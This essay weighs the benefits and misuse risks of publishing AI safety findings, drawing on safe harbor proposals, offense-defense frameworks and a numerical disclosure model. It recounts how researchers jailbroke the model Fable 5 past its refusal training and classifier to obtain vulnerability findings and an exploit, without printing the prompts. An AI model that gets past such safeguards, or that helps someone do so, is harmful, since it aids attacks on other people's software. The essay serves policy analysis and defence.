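# Publishing AI safety findings: long-term research benefits against short-term misuse risks

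## The claim that protected research is worth the risk

A safety finding is a result showing that someone can make an AI system behave harmfully, or that one of the system's safeguards fails. AI developers look for such weaknesses in their own models before and after release. University researchers, security firms, journalists and hobbyists also look for them, using whatever access the developer sells or grants them. These findings help developers fix their systems and help customers and governments judge how far they can rely on them, but they can also help people who want to misuse those systems. People who disagree about publishing safety findings mostly disagree about which of these effects is larger. The disagreement begins with the testing itself, because the leading developers' terms of service have generally forbidden outsiders to do much of it.

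### A jailbreak and the people who could use it

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, an AI model. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a security expert, explained that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse offensive hacking work and had added a classifier, a simpler program that reads each request and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. Within days, researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. They worked at Amazon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. With their prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case supplied an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's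 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. The Decoder reported that the ban lasted two weeks.

A programmer could use such a method to find and repair flaws in her own software, but a criminal could use it to find flaws in software someone else runs. Anthropic could adjust its classifier, other developers could check their own models for the same failure, and officials could act against the product, as they did here.

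A separate question is the finding's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do by other means. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading. Stamos, who organised an open letter against the ban, agreed with much of this. He considered models of this class quite good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good.

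### Terms

The Amazon method was a jailbreak, a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden material in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. It classed the Fable 5 finding as potentially narrow, and conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

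Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. In computer security, a red team has permission from the organisation it attacks. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test released models with or without the developer's explicit consent, and most of the legal trouble comes from testing without it.

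Good-faith research is testing done to improve safety and designed to avoid harm. The wording comes from the US Department of Justice, which announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. Under its definition, whether testing is in good faith depends on its purpose, the care the tester takes, and whether the tester then uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition beyond security flaws to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally disallows, such as hate speech or abusive images. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, gives research done for extortion as an example of what the definition excludes.

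In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first reports a flaw privately, then publishes after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. A company's vulnerability disclosure policy specifies which systems outsiders may test, how they should report flaws, and how long they should wait before publishing.

### The proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them at American universities, ask AI developers to make two voluntary promises. They published the paper in March 2024 alongside an open letter. Six of them later wrote a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), in which they report that the letter drew over 350 signatures.

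The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure policy. The developer would treat such research as authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would bring no claim under the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bars circumventing technical locks, and it would waive its own terms of service as far as the research requires. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith. These commitments cover only civil claims. A company cannot bind a prosecutor, and in some jurisdictions generating certain kinds of content is a crime whatever the reason, so the proposal also calls for governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

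A promise not to sue does not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account. Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would therefore make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review, and would not limit research because the results might hurt the company. It would also let suspended researchers appeal and would restore accounts it had wrongly penalised.

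In return the researchers take on duties, which the authors adapt from ordinary security practice:

- They test only the systems that the developer has placed in scope.
- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential where release would break the law, or until a pre-agreed period has passed, usually 90 days.
- They do not disrupt systems, destroy data, violate privacy or spoil the service for other users.
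- If they come upon other people's confidential data they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that researchers can justify their work afterwards to someone other than the company, in court if necessary. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for research on conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A company with that power can withdraw protection from a researcher whose results embarrass it.

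Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover some research on model safety after it saw an early draft, although the authors still found the scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne issued a standard text for its customers. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties pursue. The text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Public law has changed less. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop, in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, that the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten state measures on advanced AI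 in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbor in any of them. Connecticut's statute came closest because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes authorized tests, but it does not stop a developer from treating the tester as a misuser.

### The argument as premises

Longpre and colleagues do not set their case out formally. It comes to something like this:

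1. People outside the developers find flaws that the developers miss.
2. Developers' present rules deter some of these people from testing or from reporting what they find.
3. Legal and technical safe harbors would produce more of this research.
4. The misuse that the additional research causes would do less harm than the additional research prevents.
5. So developers should grant both safe harbors.

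The case for outside research rests partly on a long list of flaws that independent researchers found in released models. Some showed that safeguards weaken in languages with few speakers online, and others that a customer could remove safeguards through a developer's own customisation service. The list shows that outsiders find many flaws, but it is harder to know whether developers had missed all of them, since they publish little about their internal testing. A second argument holds even if the developers knew about the flaws, because a company has reasons to keep quiet about them that an outsider does not share.

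The premise that researchers are deterred rests on the authors' own experience and on a comparison of seven companies' policies. The claim that safe harbors would allow the deterred research to go ahead is a prediction, and it is probably only partly right. In a conference talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that some researchers also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test. A company's promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts would not remove that worry.

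The authors have made three claims about misuse that differ greatly in strength. The paper's abstract speaks of aligning research norms with the public interest "without exacerbating model misuse", which taken literally means no added misuse at all. In an appendix, they write only that they believe the benefits will outweigh any risks of misuse, acknowledge that "others may disagree", and call for more empirical analysis. In his talk, Longpre said that the commitments "do not protect malicious use". This last claim is the easiest to establish, but neither of the other claims follows from it, because a rule can refuse protection to every wrongdoer and still leave wrongdoers better informed. The argument needs only the claim in the appendix, which the authors state as a belief, leaving the evidence for later.

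### Permitting research, announcing a flaw, publishing the method

The premise about misuse is hard to assess when "research" can mean anything from typing a test prompt to posting a working attack. Considering three decisions separately makes it easier.

The developer decides whether to permit the research when it writes its terms and when it enforces them. Nobody else learns anything from the research at this stage, so the risk lies with the person doing it, who may be an impostor or may be careless with harmful output.

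Publishing that a flaw exists has both benefits and risks. News that Fable 5 had a jailbreak alerted customers and put pressure on Anthropic, but it also showed attackers that searching for one could succeed.

Publishing the prompts, code or procedure used to exploit a flaw lets other researchers reproduce the result and test their defences against it, but it also lets attackers exploit the flaw without having to find a method themselves.

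Existing policies already draw this kind of line, though in different places. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic allows researchers to do only the testing needed to prove a vulnerability, then asks them not to reveal even that it exists until the company notifies them. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Longpre and colleagues propose a duty that applies to "vulnerability details", so on a literal reading, a researcher could announce a flaw at once and withhold only the details for 90 days.

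After 90 days the researcher is free to publish the details, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem. This deadline suits a software company that can ship a repair before it expires. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, some methods will still work after 90 days. Someone could therefore accept that outside research is valuable and is being deterred, support both safe harbors, and still want researchers never to publish certain methods. Someone could also consistently distrust special accounts for researchers and favour publishing whatever people find without them.

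### Judging conduct after the fact

Longpre and colleagues do offer one direct argument about misuse, which they take from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (Abdo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022). That paper contains a draft bill to protect journalists and academics who study social media. Anyone could claim the protection, with or without credentials, but it would depend on their conduct. If a platform objected and sued, the researcher would have to show a court that the project served to inform the public, took reasonable care to protect users' privacy, and placed no material burden on the platform. A project that claimed good faith but later proved malicious would lose its protection. Longpre and colleagues conclude that such a safe harbor "would not enable malicious use any more than in its absence".

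The argument is persuasive for lawsuits. A thief who uses a jailbreak breaks the conditions of the protection, so the developer can still sue him. Someone with mixed motives might take a risk he would not take today, expecting to pass as a researcher. But he would have to prove his good faith afterwards, and criminal law would still apply to him.

The argument is much weaker for protecting researchers' accounts. The bill that Abdo and colleagues propose protects a researcher who gets around a platform's technical barriers, but it lets the platform keep those barriers and build new ones. This is largely why their proposal would lead to so little misuse. A technical safe harbor, by contrast, changes how the developer runs the barrier. Suppose an attacker registers as a researcher, and the developer notices a run of forbidden requests but waits a week to act while it checks his credentials.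 The attacker keeps whatever the model produced that week, even if a court or review board later finds that he acted in bad faith.

How much this helps an attacker depends on which restrictions the developer relaxes. The commitment that Longpre and colleagues drafted concerns account penalties, so a developer could honour it and still keep the model's refusals and filters in place. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention exempting researchers from moderation, which would carry more risk.

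A test of the researcher's conduct also does not cover what readers do with the research. A researcher may report a jailbreak on the first day, wait 90 days, publish the whole method and satisfy every condition. A stranger may then misuse the method, even though the researcher protected by the safe harbor did nothing wrong. This gap mattered less for social media, where Abdo and colleagues were concerned about the exposure of private data. Their bill forbids researchers to publish data that readily identifies ordinary users without consent. With a jailbreak, the published method itself may be dangerous. Longpre and colleagues note that disclosure policies typically set further criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but they do not say what those criteria should be.

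### Vetting by third parties

Companies have objected before that they cannot tell researchers from attackers. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add an exception for public-interest research to its terms of service, and Facebook considered the idea for months before rejecting it for that reason. Abdo and colleagues replied that the law makes such distinctions elsewhere, for instance when it lets medical researchers use health records. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling the two groups apart is the central difficulty of a technical safe harbor, but they think it is manageable if someone other than the developer decides who qualifies as a researcher.

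They would prefer to give the job to universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that supplies researchers with computing and data. Each organisation would admit its own researchers, and the developer could trace their use of the model to that organisation's access keys. They cite as a precedent the University of Michigan, which acted as an intermediary for researchers who wanted Meta's user data.

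The authors sketch an alternative for developers that will not share control. Researchers register their names, affiliations, topics and timeline in advance. If the developer's systems flag an unregistered account, the developer may suspend it. If the account is registered, the developer checks whether a recognised institution backs it, whether the violations fit the stated topic, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing without advance notice. A developer that still has doubts may suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher may appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about 30 days. The authors expect this process to "rule out the vast majority of malicious actors", which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

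The reply answers the objection about accounts largely by giving up on judging conduct afterwards. Access now depends on who the researcher is, which Abdo and colleagues had avoided because people without formal credentials do a great deal of useful work. One of the paper's own authors, Reid Southen, is an artist with no institution beside his name on the title page. He tested the image generator Midjourney for copied material and had his account suspended repeatedly. Under the registration scheme he would need a sponsor. In the authors' preferred version, each sponsoring organisation is responsible for any misuse tied to its keys, so it may well turn away the projects that look most dangerous, including some of those most worth doing.

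## What a published finding gives attackers and defenders

Vetting determines who may test a model but doesn't limit what a stranger can do with the published result, so judging the premise about misuse still requires knowing who gains from publication, and by how much. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors to consider. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, when people on both sides of the dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security, and they doubted that those arguments apply to AI.

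"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" examines only whether publishing research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and civilian control over research. By its account, a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if he would have had the knowledge without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. He might make the discovery himself or get it from another attacker, and where attackers share freely, one discovery can equip many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one has to consider the whole population of attackers, even if the most capable, usually a state, needs no help, because many others have much less talent and computing power.

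Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration. They say a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, rather than what difference her own paper makes. That rule is hard on someone acting alone, because if her rivals will publish next month whatever she does, she delays the finding by only a month and loses the credit. But it seems the right question to ask about a safe harbor, because a developer that grants one changes the rules for every researcher at once.

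The attacker must also be able to understand and apply what he reads. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others leave the attacker to supply money, equipment and skill. Even purely defensive work can help him. A University of Washington team built Grover, which generates fake news articles, partly to help detect them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect than unfiltered ones, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to hand out detectors freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning about tools that find software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders can use.

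### The attackers in the middle

Publication therefore most helps people who have enough skill to use a finding but not enough to have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researcher publishes. It extends to very capable attackers if only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, and to beginners if an exploit takes no skill to run.

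An AI publication may contain a scientific idea, code and model weights, each most useful to different people. The idea matters most to attackers who can write their own code but would not quite have reached the idea themselves. The code matters to people with less skill. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, matter most to people who could not afford the training. For example, a researcher who has removed a model's safeguards could publish an explanation of her method, her script or the modified model itself.

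This separation is harder to maintain with jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are pieces of text, so an example printed in a paper may be the working attack. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote before language models could produce much reliable code. A reader who once needed the researchers' script can now ask a model to write one from the paper's description. To the extent that this works, withholding the code protects less than it did in 2020.

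### What defenders gain

A publication can help defenders by teaching them how to build a defence or by alerting them to a problem, but it helps less if they already have the knowledge or would have reached it on their own. An alert is useful when a system has many hidden flaws and nobody knows which ones matter, but redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse the technology. Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers, to reach the relevant insights on their own more often than attackers do. The developer of a hosted model (one that customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights) may therefore learn less from a published flaw than its customers and competitors do.

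Defenders also need the capacity to absorb and apply the finding, and then people to work on a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many additional people or organisations a disclosure would bring to the problem. In AI security, it may bring fewer than one would hope. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 among papers from security conferences and journals, although NeurIPS and several other leading AI conferences had more defence papers than attack papers.

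Zhang's explanation is that a researcher can publish an attack that works once, against one version of one model, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Universities can also demonstrate a weakness more easily than build and maintain a protected product. If this explanation is right, a published jailbreak may attract more people to write the next jailbreak than to prevent it. But the count covers only published work, and Zhang concedes that companies have little reason to publish their defences, so the true imbalance could be smaller.

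A weakness may have no solution, however many people work on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness lies in the fundamentals of the system or could be removed by a superficial change, whether detecting the attack is possible and useful, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. If a solution exists, it must then reach everyone at risk. One company can change the code of its own website, but other solutions require action from millions of people, some of whom will find it too expensive or inconvenient.

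### Software, locks, viruses and bombs

Software flaws do well on nearly all of these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers would often have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.

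Physical locks have much the same kind of flaw, but no cheap repair. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels, offices and apartment buildings use. Someone with one ordinary key could work out the key that opened every door. Owners could remove the weakness by giving up master keys, but master keys are useful, and someone would have to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he had followed the custom of publishing flaws in computer security, where repairs are cheap to distribute.

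Defenders may have no way to counter some viruses. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and research that helped someone make a comparably difficult virus would do little to help defenders. The same kind of publication might be justified if scientists could develop a treatment in reasonable time.

Nuclear engineering is the extreme case of research that helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, when it would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. No adequate defence against the bomb existed. Defenders could build minor protections such as bunkers, but they needed only basic facts about blast and fallout to do so, not centrifuge designs. Shevlane and Dafoe note, however, that a country with its own bomb may deter an attack.

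### Secrecy when attackers can keep trying

Security specialists had asked when openness helps long before AI researchers did. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who tried to explain why programmers distrust secrecy and soldiers depend on it. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
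|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A new jailbreak for a hosted model probably belongs under information sharing, because both the developer and criminals can act on it. That is a reason to tell the developer before the public.

In Swire's explanation, a hidden trap works well against an enemy who gets one attempt, but badly against one who can easily attack again and learn from each failure, as hackers can with firewalls and mass-market software. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton blog, bases the distinction on whether an attacker can easily probe the system. AI models are mostly like software in this respect, because a prompt costs very little. A hosted model is somewhat harder to probe, since its developer can watch for suspicious requests and close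 accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model can test it as much as they like without anyone noticing.

Swire also thought that advocates of open source had tacitly assumed that outsiders already know everything relevant, so attackers learn nothing new from disclosure. Adam Shostack disputed this in a reply on the blog Shostack + Friends (2004). He wrote that information moves in a public market, a restricted one among official partners, and an underground one. The case for disclosure then requires only that attackers already know enough, which is an easier condition to meet. If criminals trade jailbreaks among themselves, defenders may learn more than criminals do when one is published.

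### Whether the owner wants to fix it

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that terrorists might use. Its answer is different for general information, which analysts can study to find unknown weaknesses, than for target-specific information, which reveals weaknesses the government already knows about.

General information speeds up the search for weaknesses on both sides. Terrorists want to keep looking for a better target, but searching costs them money, and every delay gives the government time to fix the weaknesses it finds. If the government finds and fixes weaknesses much faster, it gains from release even though the terrorists also learn something. If the terrorists search much better, any release is a mistake. Shapiro and Siegel consider that case highly unlikely because a small underground group cannot match the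 analysts of a whole society. Their assumption is less reliable for AI, where the attackers include states and many criminals.

Research that exposes a weakness can also show how to fix it. For example, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to study the American border screening system, and found that terrorists could evade it by degrading the quality of their prints. They also found a remedy: taking prints from more fingers when someone's prints were poor. This improved the system even against people who knew exactly how it worked.

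Releasing information about a specific target's weakness makes terrorists more likely to learn of it, but usually makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel favour release when terrorists probably already know about the weakness and the protective gain is large. For example, anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol. But if the swabs that airports use to detect explosives missed a whole class of them, finding that out would take considerable research, so Shapiro and Siegel would not release the information. A classifier's blind spot is very similar to the flaw in the swabs, but it will probably not stay secret as long because an attacker can try a classifier thousands of times.

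Shapiro and Siegel give more attention than Shevlane and Dafoe to whether a target's owner wants to protect it. An owner suffers only part of the harm from an attack, so it tends to spend too little on preventing one. American electricity companies kept few spares of the customised transformers they depended on, and began to take stockpiling seriously only after many published articles about the danger. A private warning would have reached the companies without pressuring them. This supports the argument that developers have reasons to keep quiet about their models' flaws, and it is a reason to publish at least the fact that a flaw exists when a developer is slow to fix it.

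Officials have political reasons to keep weaknesses secret. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists later attacked. The officials were all alumni of one training programme, and only 38% of those invited replied. Still, a company's lawyers would presumably reason the same way.

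### From AI research to safety findings

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on cases rather than measurements. Their main argument is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life. When they wrote, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. A detector might identify the fake, but deploying it could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing, and interrupting genuine conversations with false alarms.

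This argument is strongest for research that creates a new ability, such as cloning voices or generating text. A safety finding usually concerns a safeguard against the abuse of such an ability. Suppose a company that sells synthetic voices checks that each speaker has consented, and a researcher finds a way around the check. The company can repair the check, even though society still cannot stop trusting voices. The flaw that a safety finding exposes may therefore have a fix even when the misuse behind it has none. The fix is much less useful if a criminal can get the same voice from another supplier. Shapiro and Siegel found the same complication with physical targets, where protecting one site can send the attacker to another.

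Some safety findings involve no attacker, such as a finding that a model can turn abusive in ordinary conversation. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss such cases briefly in an appendix and observe that the remedy is mainly to fix the technology itself. Publishing these findings gives criminals little and helps users learn what to avoid. A warning drawn from voice fraud would be far too pessimistic for such findings.

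*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues directly for carrying over the habits of computer security. Security researchers once faced the barriers that AI researchers face now, it says, and today's disclosure procedures grew out of those conflicts. Giving researchers access can lead to a sturdier product whose guarantees people understand better, and ignoring researchers does not make them go away. The argument concerns what a research community does over many years, which assessing one publication at a time will tend to miss. It doesn't show that the community needs to publish every working attack, and the habits it recommends developed around flaws that vendors could generally repair.

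### Where the flaw can be fixed

How well the comparison with software holds depends mainly on how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can remove a weakness everywhere it exists. This varies a good deal among AI models.

A weakness in a single hosted model is the most favourable case for publication after a delay, because one company controls every copy and can change a filter or replace the model for all customers at once. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new guardrails within weeks of the jailbreak. Such a change may block only the known wording of an attack, so a researcher should check for variants before treating the flaw as fixed. Because one company can act for everyone, a private report also gets most of the defensive benefit before the public learns anything, provided that someone competent receives it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reports that 82%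 of AI vendors have no AI-specific disclosure policy, though many of them may regard their ordinary policies as sufficient.

Models with downloadable weights, like master-keyed locks, are hard to fix once a flaw is published. The developer can release a corrected model but cannot recall the copies people already have. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the security benefits of open-source software largely do not extend to open models at present. A programmer can find and change a faulty line of code, but nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights in that way. The less expensive repairs are further safety training and "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget something, but the paper reports that neither is robust. A lasting repair would probably require retraining the model, which is very expensive. Output filters do not solve the problem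 either, because people running their own copies can leave them out.

The marginal risk of publishing a jailbreak for a downloadable model may be small. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety training altogether, and an attacker who can do that has little use for a jailbreak. Defenders may have no other way to learn of the jailbreak. Swire thought disclosure helps most where there are many third-party users and nobody who can contact or command them all, which describes the businesses running their own copies of an open model. These businesses can't fix the weights, but they can add a filter or choose a different model.

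The risk is larger if the finding also works on other models. *Dark LLMs* (2025) warns that attackers can use one model to write jailbreaks for another, so a method that gives them nothing new against an open model might still work against a hosted one. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the line of work a paper belongs to, including what others will make of it. That advice matters most here, because a crude method that works on one weak model may be harmless in itself but still show others how to build a better one.

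A weakness common to all current models poses the hardest problem because it may have no full fix. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known remedy. Researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations that cause a classifier to misidentify them. Software has some permanent flaws too, but they are much more common in AI. Developers may have only partial defences by the end of a 90-day deadline.

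Secrecy is also hardest to organise when many models share a weakness. Shapiro and Siegel thought that selective sharing suits target-specific information, because the government already knows whose target it is. Officials often don't know which experts could use more general information. A researcher who finds a jailbreak for one hosted model knows whom to tell. If her method works on every model, she would have to tell competing developers, the companies that host open models, and the researchers most likely to find a remedy, and any of them might leak it.

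Graded disclosure, in which a researcher publishes some of a finding and restricts the rest, partly resolves the conflict between informing defenders and helping attackers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which deals with undisclosed software flaws, takes this approach. Its public tables give counts for each group of weaknesses under anonymous labels, so readers can check the arithmetic behind the reported figures. The code, instructions, patches and records of what the AI agents did are available only under controlled access, so outsiders have limited means of rerunning the experiment.

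## A model for comparing publication, secrecy and deterred research

Nobody knows enough to calculate the harm a real finding will do, but an invented example shows which quantities matter most and when changing one of them reverses the answer.

### One flaw and three choices

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak for a hosted model before any attacker does. Once attackers know it, they cause losses of L per month until the developer fixes it. If the researcher says nothing, attackers find the jailbreak at a rediscovery rate of r per month, and the developer finds and fixes it unaided after M months. Let L be 10, r be 0.05 and M be 24. These numbers are illustrative, and the unit of loss is arbitrary.

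The cost of silence depends on when attackers catch up. The chance that they have found the jailbreak by month t is 1 − e^(−rt), which comes to about 5% after one month, 45% after a year and 70% after two years. Multiplying this chance by L gives the expected loss at month t, and adding up those losses until the developer's fix gives:

Cost of secrecy = L × (M − (1 − e^(−rM)) / r)

The term subtracted from M is how long attackers are expected to remain ignorant, which is about 14 months here. That leaves 10 months of exposure, so the harm from secrecy is about 100.

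If the researcher publishes the whole method at once and the developer takes 2 months to fix the flaw, attackers have 2 months to use it and the harm is 20. If she reports it privately and the developer takes 3 months, the formula applies with 3 in place of 24. Attackers then have only a 14% chance of finding the jailbreak before the fix, and little time to use it if they do, so the harm is about 2.

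The results change if there is no fix within the 24 months. The table also includes a researcher who reports privately and publishes after 3 months whatever happens.

| The researcher's choice | Month of the fix, if there is one | Cost with that fix | Cost over 24 months with no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Publishes at once | 2 | 20 | 240 |
| Reports privately and never publishes | 3 | 2 | 100 |
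| Reports privately and publishes after 3 months | 3 | 2 | 212 |

If the developer can fix the flaw quickly, reporting it privately is far better than publishing it or staying silent. If it cannot, publishing is the worst choice, and waiting 90 days first barely helps. Immediate publication is better than silence as long as the fix arrives within about ten months.

The comparison between publication and silence also depends heavily on the rediscovery rate. A rate of 5% a month would be high for ordinary software, for which CyberScoop reported estimates from under 6% to almost 20% a year. At 20% a year, silence would lead to a loss of about 46. At 6%, the loss would be about 14, less than from immediate publication, although a private report would still lead to the smallest loss. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) notes that a government deciding whether to disclose a software flaw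 has to consider the same rate. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between software vendors, their users and a hacker, and similarly finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with few resources. Jailbreaks may well meet that condition more often than software flaws do.

Other well-meaning people may also find the flaw. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the value of a report depends on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. If such people found the flaw at the same rate of 5% a month and the developer acted on their reports at once, the loss from the first researcher's silence would fall from 100 to about 49. Each additional researcher would therefore add less benefit if a safe harbor attracted many of them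 to the same few models.

The monthly loss L has no effect on the ranking, because halving it halves every figure in the table. L matters when the researcher weighs the harm against benefits that the table omits, such as warning customers or prompting other developers to check their own models. If the finding's marginal risk is negligible, L is close to zero and the choice depends on those benefits.

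### Setting a deadline

A private report leads to a loss of only 2 because the developer fixes the flaw in 3 months. If the fix took a year, the loss would be about 30, which is more than the loss from publishing at once. A developer that suffers only part of the loss may well take that long if nobody presses it.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem for software. A planner acting in the public interest, such as the coordinating centre CERT/CC, gives the vendor a protected period in which to release a patch and then discloses the flaw. The vendor chooses how quickly to work, knowing that a hurried patch costs more. Meanwhile, the chance that an attacker has found the flaw rises every day.

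*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) summarised the results of an early version. In that version, neither immediate disclosure nor permanent secrecy was best for society. Vendors released patches too slowly without a deadline, so the planner should set a shorter deadline than the vendor would like. This remained true when some users failed to install the patch.

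The threat of publication at a deadline gives developers a reason to hurry, but once a deadline has been missed, extending it can do less harm than publishing. Suppose the developer in the example misses the 3-month deadline and needs 6 months. Publishing on schedule would bring the total harm to about 32, compared with about 8 if the researcher waited quietly for the fix. But if developers expect extensions, they have less reason to hurry. When Ozment wrote, CERT/CC's policy was a compromise that set a 45-day limit and allowed possible extensions for flaws that were particularly difficult to fix.

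Ozment complained that the model does not properly weigh the cost of early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery. He also summarised a rival model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, which deals with part of this problem. In that model, no single deadline suits every flaw, and the planner should adjust the deadline to how hard the flaw is to patch, how dangerous it is and what kind of people use the product. When a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

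Both results apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models remains dangerous until the slowest company responds, so publishing it when the fastest is ready would expose the other companies' customers. If no company knows how to fix the weakness, threatening to publish cannot produce a fix. A deadline may still push a company to take other steps, such as warning customers or restricting a feature, but the researcher should then be prepared to publish a warning and withhold the method.

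### Is finding flaws worthwhile?

So far, the researcher already has her jailbreak and only has to decide what to do with it. A safe harbor would also lead more people to look for flaws, which may not be a good use of their time even if they mean well. Eric Rescorla raised this doubt about software in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004; journal version 2005).

He compared two scenarios for the same flaw. In the first, a benign researcher finds it and the vendor announces it together with a patch. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack everyone who is slow to install the patch, at a total cost of C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first, and a small group exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then announces the flaw, which adds the same cost C_pub as in the first scenario.

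It is obviously better for the benign researcher to find the flaw first than for the attacker to do so. But if the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps no attacker will ever find it. Writing p for the probability that one does, Rescorla concluded that disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

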